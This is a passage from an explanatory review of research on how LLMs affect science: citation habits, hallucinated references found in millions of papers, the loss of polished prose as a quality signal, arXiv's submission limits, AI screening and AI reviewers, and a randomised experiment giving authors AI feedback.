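| Citations, also same first author | −1.0% | −1.3% (n.s.) | −0.6% (n.s.) |

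The difference in the age of cited work is the most robust. It remains on arXiv and bioRxiv among papers by the same first author, and on SSRN among papers by the same last author. The difference in book citations mostly disappears in these comparisons, which suggests that people who use LLMs already tended to cite more books. On arXiv, LLM-assisted papers cite slightly *more* famous work than other papers in their field, and only slightly less famous work than other papers by the same first author.

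This comparison still can't show that LLMs found the newer papers. A chemist might use ChatGPT mainly when writing about new topics, where most of the relevant work is recent.

### AI as a research method

A much larger study seems to contradict the idea that AI broadens science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive almost five times as many citations as those who don't, but that AI research covers a narrower range of topics.

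Hao and colleagues use "AI" to mean a research method. They trained a language model to pick out papers whose titles and abstracts describe AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total. Most of the period they studied predates ChatGPT, and the common methods include some as old as principal component analysis, a statistical technique for simplifying data. The Science study instead counts the use of AI in writing, such as having ChatGPT polish an abstract. A geologist who trains a neural network on earthquake records but writes the paper herself would therefore count as an AI user only in Hao and colleagues' study.

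Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another language model to map the papers, with similar subjects close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how wide an area each batch covered. AI papers covered an area 4.63 percent smaller, and the area was smaller in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues think this is mainly because AI methods need data, so researchers who use them gather around questions with plenty of data.

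They also found that two papers citing the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite each other than two papers citing the same non-AI paper. Citations are more unequal among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers, where 0 means that every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 means that a single paper gets them all. But the papers that cite a given AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper, so the narrowing doesn't come from AI papers having narrower uses.

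These findings are compatible with the results in Science, since each scientist could cite slightly newer papers while the field as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. Hao and colleagues describe their evidence on LLMs as preliminary and acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that whole disciplines were converging after 2022.

AI methods don't always narrow research either. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, provided predicted structures for many proteins whose structures were unknown. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins then grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins whose structures were already known. In this case, AI filled a gap in the data that would usually keep researchers away from a neglected question.

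### References that don't exist

LLMs can also cite papers that don't exist. They produce plausible text, and a plausible title and author list may not match any real paper. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early test in which 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were entirely made up.

Yin and three co-authors from the Science study helped measure how many such references end up in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in two large catalogues, allowing for small spelling differences, and found 95.1 percent. They then used an LLM to remove news articles and other non-academic sources and to correct badly extracted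 titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some real papers still can't be found this way, for example because a catalogue lists only the original title of a translated article. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the share of unmatched references just before ChatGPT's release as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source, and their results agreed with the estimates.

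By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39 percent of all references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four sources in 2025, including a projection for the last months of the year. Most of the affected papers contain only a few. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, about 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published version.

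The steepest rise began in mid-2024, just as the Science study's data end. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scientists first used LLMs for writing and only later used AI search tools to find references. If so, few of the scientists covered by the Science study got references from an LLM, and its citation results are weak evidence of what happens when many do.

The newer data seem less favourable to the idea that AI broadened scientists' reading. Real scientists named in invented references have on average 68.8 percent more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tend to be by more productive and more cited scientists, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. People who leave an invented paper in their reference list may be unusually careless, so they may not represent LLM users in general. The two studies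 also use different measures. Citing a famous chemist's new paper, which has few citations, would count as a move away from well-known work in the Science study but as a move towards well-known scientists in Zhao and colleagues' study.

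## How can papers be judged when polished writing is cheap?

Editors can't read every submission closely, and good prose used to help them decide where to spend their time. It helps much less now that LLMs have made it easy to produce. Journals and preprint servers can limit how much people submit, ask authors to disclose AI use, or use AI for some of the judging, but each of these takes up somebody's time or limits somebody's access. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations instead, though it isn't yet clear whether they have.

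### Why good prose was informative

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes two ways people can show what is in their minds to someone who has no reason to trust them. One is a costly signal, an idea the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973 to explain why people might study subjects they will never use. A signal works if sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality it is meant to show but not for people who lack it.

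Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author would spend up to ten days of work to get a serious reading from an editor. A chemist who understands her result can write it up in polished English in four days, while a colleague with a muddled result would need fifteen. Only she finds the polishing worthwhile, so the editor can tell them apart by their prose. If an LLM lets both of them polish a paper in one day, they both will, and the editor can no longer tell them apart this way.

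Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a signal can remain partly informative if AI reduces the effort it takes but some authors still need more than others. If AI halves the two polishing times, to 2 and 7.5 days, the muddled author still needs longer. But if the reward is worth ten days of work, he will now polish his paper too. Polish would distinguish the two authors only if the reward were worth between 2 and 7.5 days, and a publication that helps someone get a permanent job is worth far more than that.

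The other way is to do something that is nearly impossible without the relevant knowledge. Before LLMs, a mathematician who explained a proof clearly had probably understood it. Now someone who hasn't understood the proof can use an LLM to produce a fluent explanation, though they may not be able to answer a reader's follow-up questions.

When AI makes polished writing easy to produce, journals can no longer screen papers by their prose. A journal that receives 100 papers, 30 of them strong, and sends only the well-written ones to reviewers would filter out few of the 70 weak papers if most of those were well written too.

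| | Strong papers that pass | Weak papers that pass | Strong share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% |
| With LLMs | 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 30% |

In the second row, the share of strong papers is the same as if the editor had ignored the prose. If the reviewers still have time for only 38 papers and the editor picks those at random from the 90 that pass, the reviewers will see about 11 strong papers instead of 24.

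The real loss is probably smaller. Among ordinary papers on arXiv and bioRxiv, those with dense prose had only about a tenth higher odds of publication. In the example, an advantage of that size would raise the chance that a paper is strong from 30 to 32 percent. But editors notice more about writing than the length of words and sentences, so their judgment of prose may have been a better guide than this measure.

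Polished writing was also an unfair signal. A careful chemist in Seoul who needed 12 days to produce polished English would have given up, and the editor would have assumed she was careless. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that people may sometimes be better off without such a signal, depending on what replaces it.

### Reputation as a replacement

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on "author pedigree and institutional affiliation" as prose becomes less informative. The chemist in Seoul would then lose what she had gained, because her university might count against her even though her English no longer did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect people without institutional backing to lose the most. They give the example of a student in a country without a working accreditation system, who could once win over a busy professor with a thoughtful email.

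Something like this has happened in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. In April 2023 the company gave workers on some of its paid plans a tool that wrote a letter for a specific job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Before the tool arrived, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to get a callback. Afterwards this correlation fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22 percent.

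Letters written without the tool lost value too, so people who did their own writing were also hurt by the change. The drop was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed sooner that the letters had changed. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool came out, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the tool caused. Cui and colleagues also found no change in overall hiring or wages. Freelancer.com ranks bids by reputation score by default, so employers had an obvious replacement for the letters.

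For science, the evidence is much thinner. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but many authors post their papers on arXiv first, where a reviewer can look up the names. Papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings whether or not a preprint was available, possibly because they were better papers. The link between prestige and ratings was somewhat stronger when authors had posted the paper before the review began.

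Visible names gave papers from the top of a ten-step scale of institutions a small advantage over papers from the bottom, between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a rating out of 10, depending on how the researchers combined co-authors' institutions. The lowest figure could easily be due to chance. Reputation mattered most for borderline papers, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. Authors also choose whether to post early, so the same pattern would appear if well-known laboratories rushed their best work onto arXiv.

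These results cover only one year, so they can't show whether reputation has become more important since ChatGPT was released. Repeating the comparison on ICLR reviews from before 2023 would be a good test of the warning.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Preprint servers also have to decide what to let in, and arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 its computer science section began requiring proof that review articles had been accepted elsewhere. The Decoder reported that arXiv considered many of the reviews it received to be little more than annotated bibliographies. From January 2026 new authors needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author, where an academic email address had previously been enough, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers (Gault, 2026).

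The endorsement rule relies on connections, as Kusumegi and colleagues feared editors would. A doctoral student at a large physics department can ask a colleague for an endorsement, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Papers that moderators reject count towards the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was submitting many poor papers and using up moderators' time, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. According to Boboris, the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

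Times Higher Education reported that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit, so the record doesn't prove that it failed. But the limit was never likely to reduce the total by much. The average arXiv author in the Science study posted fewer than three preprints in 2022, so a limit of two a month affects very few people. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

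Monthly submissions to arXiv grew by about 9.6 percent a year between September 2016 and September 2024. At that pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did. AI tools probably account for a good part of this gap, but we can't tell how much from the total.

One reason is that AI is also a popular subject. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, and some of that growth comes from people who moved into the field or started studying LLMs. Their papers would have added to the total even if they had written them without AI. As with the submissions to Organization Science, the number of authors may also have grown, and AI may have helped with papers that people would have written anyway.

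The comparison with the earlier trend could also understate AI's contribution, since scientists were already using LLMs by September 2024. Submissions per author would be more informative than the total. Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories, but larger research groups or stronger pressure to publish could explain part of the rise.

### Who pays for limits and disclosure?

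The main advantage of limiting each person's submissions is that nobody has to decide whether AI wrote a paper. Lindebaum (2026) recommends limits in *Journals should cap each author's submissions* because journals can't enforce bans on AI. Limits take moderators little work, but they delay good papers along with bad ones. They also favour people in large groups. Each person can submit two papers a month to arXiv, so ten co-authors who take turns can submit 20.

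Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time arXiv's volunteers have. She argues that people who use AI and laboratory automation can go from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. A researcher who really works that fast will have to wait or post elsewhere. But without a limit, other authors have to wait while moderators deal with the backlog. arXiv introduced the limit partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools.

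Disclosing AI use takes authors only a few minutes, and arXiv already allows AI on that condition. Filimonovic and colleagues want journals to add a standard field to each article where authors state whether they used AI and for what, such as to polish the language or help with code. They oppose bans, which they think would lead people to hide their AI use and make it impossible to tell honest users from dishonest ones. They also warn that AI detectors often flag the writing of non-native speakers. A ban that relied on detectors would therefore hurt many of the people who benefit most from help with English.

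Nobody can check authors' statements about their AI use, and Liang and colleagues' sample suggests that few authors volunteer them. If reviewers think less of papers that mention AI, authors who tell the truth are at a disadvantage. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the number of papers or show which ones are good. It is more useful for research, since a reliable record of who used AI would have avoided much of the Science study's difficulty with detecting AI use.

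### Letting AI screen the papers

A journal that can't have experts review every submission could reject the rest unread or have AI check them. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) shows with an economic model that AI checks can raise the value of the journal's approval, although one might expect them to lower it.

In Fourie's main example, experts review a quarter of the papers and make no mistakes. If AI checks the rest, it passes three quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the bad ones. Readers can see whether the journal approved a paper, but not how. The value of approval is the difference in average quality between approved papers and all the others. The table applies these numbers to two journals, one that receives mostly weak papers and another that receives mostly good ones.

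| Good papers among submissions | Papers the experts don't reach | Good among approved | Good among the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Rejected unread | 100% | 24% | 76 points |
| 30% | Checked by AI | 70% | 9% | 61 points |
| 60% | Rejected unread | 100% | 53% | 47 points |
| 60% | Checked by AI | 89% | 25% | 64 points |

Rejecting papers unread always leaves a higher share of good papers in the approved group than AI screening does. But when most submissions are good, it also turns away many good papers, and approval becomes a weaker sign of quality because the unapproved papers are nearly as good. With these numbers, AI screening makes approval more valuable once good papers exceed 41 percent of submissions. It is also better for authors, since 81 percent of good papers get approved instead of 25 percent.

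But authors can use the same AI. If a program checks whether a paper reports its sample size or cites the right literature, an author can run it first and fix whatever it flags, without improving the underlying research. If this is easy enough, every paper passes, and the check loses its value in the same way as polished prose. Rejecting unread papers then makes approval more valuable whenever fewer than half of submissions are good.

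Screening also changes what readers can infer about an author from a missing approval. A rejection is weak evidence against a paper when a journal rejects most papers unread, but stronger evidence after an AI check. In Fourie's model, this narrows the gap between how readers value rejected work by prestigious and less prestigious authors when both groups rarely produce good papers, and widens it when both usually do. So AI screening could help or hurt less prestigious authors even if the program never sees their names.

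### AI reviewers

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest going further, with "reviewer agents" that check a paper's methods for inconsistencies, verify its claims and perhaps judge how new it is. They leave open whether this would help reviewers focus on substance or create new problems.

In their ICLR study, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviewers recognised good papers to some extent but preferred polished text. A journal that relied on AI reviewers could reward fluent prose just as it stopped being a useful sign of a paper's quality.

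AI reviewers also respond to reputation. The ICLR researchers gave 600 submissions to five AI models and varied only the description of the author. With four of the models, a paper's rating rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points when its author was described as a famous senior researcher instead of a little-known one. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar test, in which an AI reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of papers attributed to less prestigious institutions and 6.7 percent of identical papers attributed to more prestigious ones.

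This bias should be easier to reduce in AI reviewers than in people. An editor can remove the authors' names before giving a paper to an AI model, but a human reviewer may still recognize the paper from a preprint. The preference for polish is harder to remove because the prose is part of the paper. Editors can get AI reviews easily, but authors must spend time answering any mistaken criticism in them.

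### An experiment with AI feedback

AI can also comment on a paper before researchers submit it to a journal, which gives them a chance to improve it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* used a randomised experiment to test whether they take that chance. Yin, who co-wrote the Science study, helped lead the experiment with researchers at Northwestern University, and others from Stanford and Emory took part.

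The researchers picked a random half of the arXiv preprints and emailed each paper's authors a private link to AI comments on it. They did not email the other authors. Several AI programs wrote the comments, which included a review, suggestions for a better title and a grammar check. The emails went out in June 2024 for papers from January to March, and in August for papers from April to June.

The researchers dropped 3,320 papers whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out, since the feedback couldn't have influenced those revisions. That left 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without. According to the abstract, the team delivered feedback for more than 31,000 preprints and more than 45,000 researchers, but those totals cover both groups, and only about half of the papers received feedback.

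In the month after the emails, authors posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper with feedback and 0.039 without. The relative increase was 12.6 percent, but that amounts to fewer than 80 extra revisions among more than 15,000 papers. Many authors may never have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. Revisions in the feedback group also seemed to include more substantive changes, such as discussions of ethics or novelty, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

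They then used the same kind of detector as the Science study to check what authors wrote over the following year. Among people whose earlier abstracts had shown little sign of AI, the average alpha score was 0.150 for those who had received feedback and 0.142 for the others. Because the people who got an email were chosen at random, errors in the detector should affect both groups equally. The experiment also avoids the timing problem in the Science study, since the researchers chose the dates.

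The effects were clearest among authors who probably had the least access to advice from colleagues. The table gives the relative increases for these groups. (An h-index of 10 means that a scientist has 10 papers with at least 10 citations each.)

| Group | Increase in revisions | Increase in later AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| Authors only in countries where English isn't an official language | 19.9% | 8.2% |
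| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Authors with a lower h-index | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Authors earlier in their careers | 18.9% | 6.2% |

The estimates for the opposite groups, such as authors with long careers, were small and could have been due to chance. The contrast is most convincing for language, because the estimated effect on revisions in English-speaking countries was close to zero. It is weaker for career length and h-index, where the researchers can't rule out a moderate effect among established scientists. The groups also overlap, since people early in their careers usually have a low h-index, so the four rows aren't independent evidence.

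Authors in the control group received no email, so some of the effect could have come from the reminder rather than the comments. Someone who gets a message about her paper may remember a mistake she had meant to correct. The researchers considered sending the control group an email without feedback but thought people would dismiss it as spam. They argue that a reminder wouldn't explain the substantive changes or the greater use of AI a year later.

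Nobody measured whether the papers got better. A new version can introduce errors as well as remove them, and authors may have followed bad advice. The experiment is also too small to show whether feedback helped papers reach a journal. Feedback led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Even if each of these had turned a rejection into a publication, the publication rate would have risen by only half a percentage point, and with about 15,500 papers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large. A better test would give feedback to authors who had asked for it, then have experts compare the two versions without knowing which came first.
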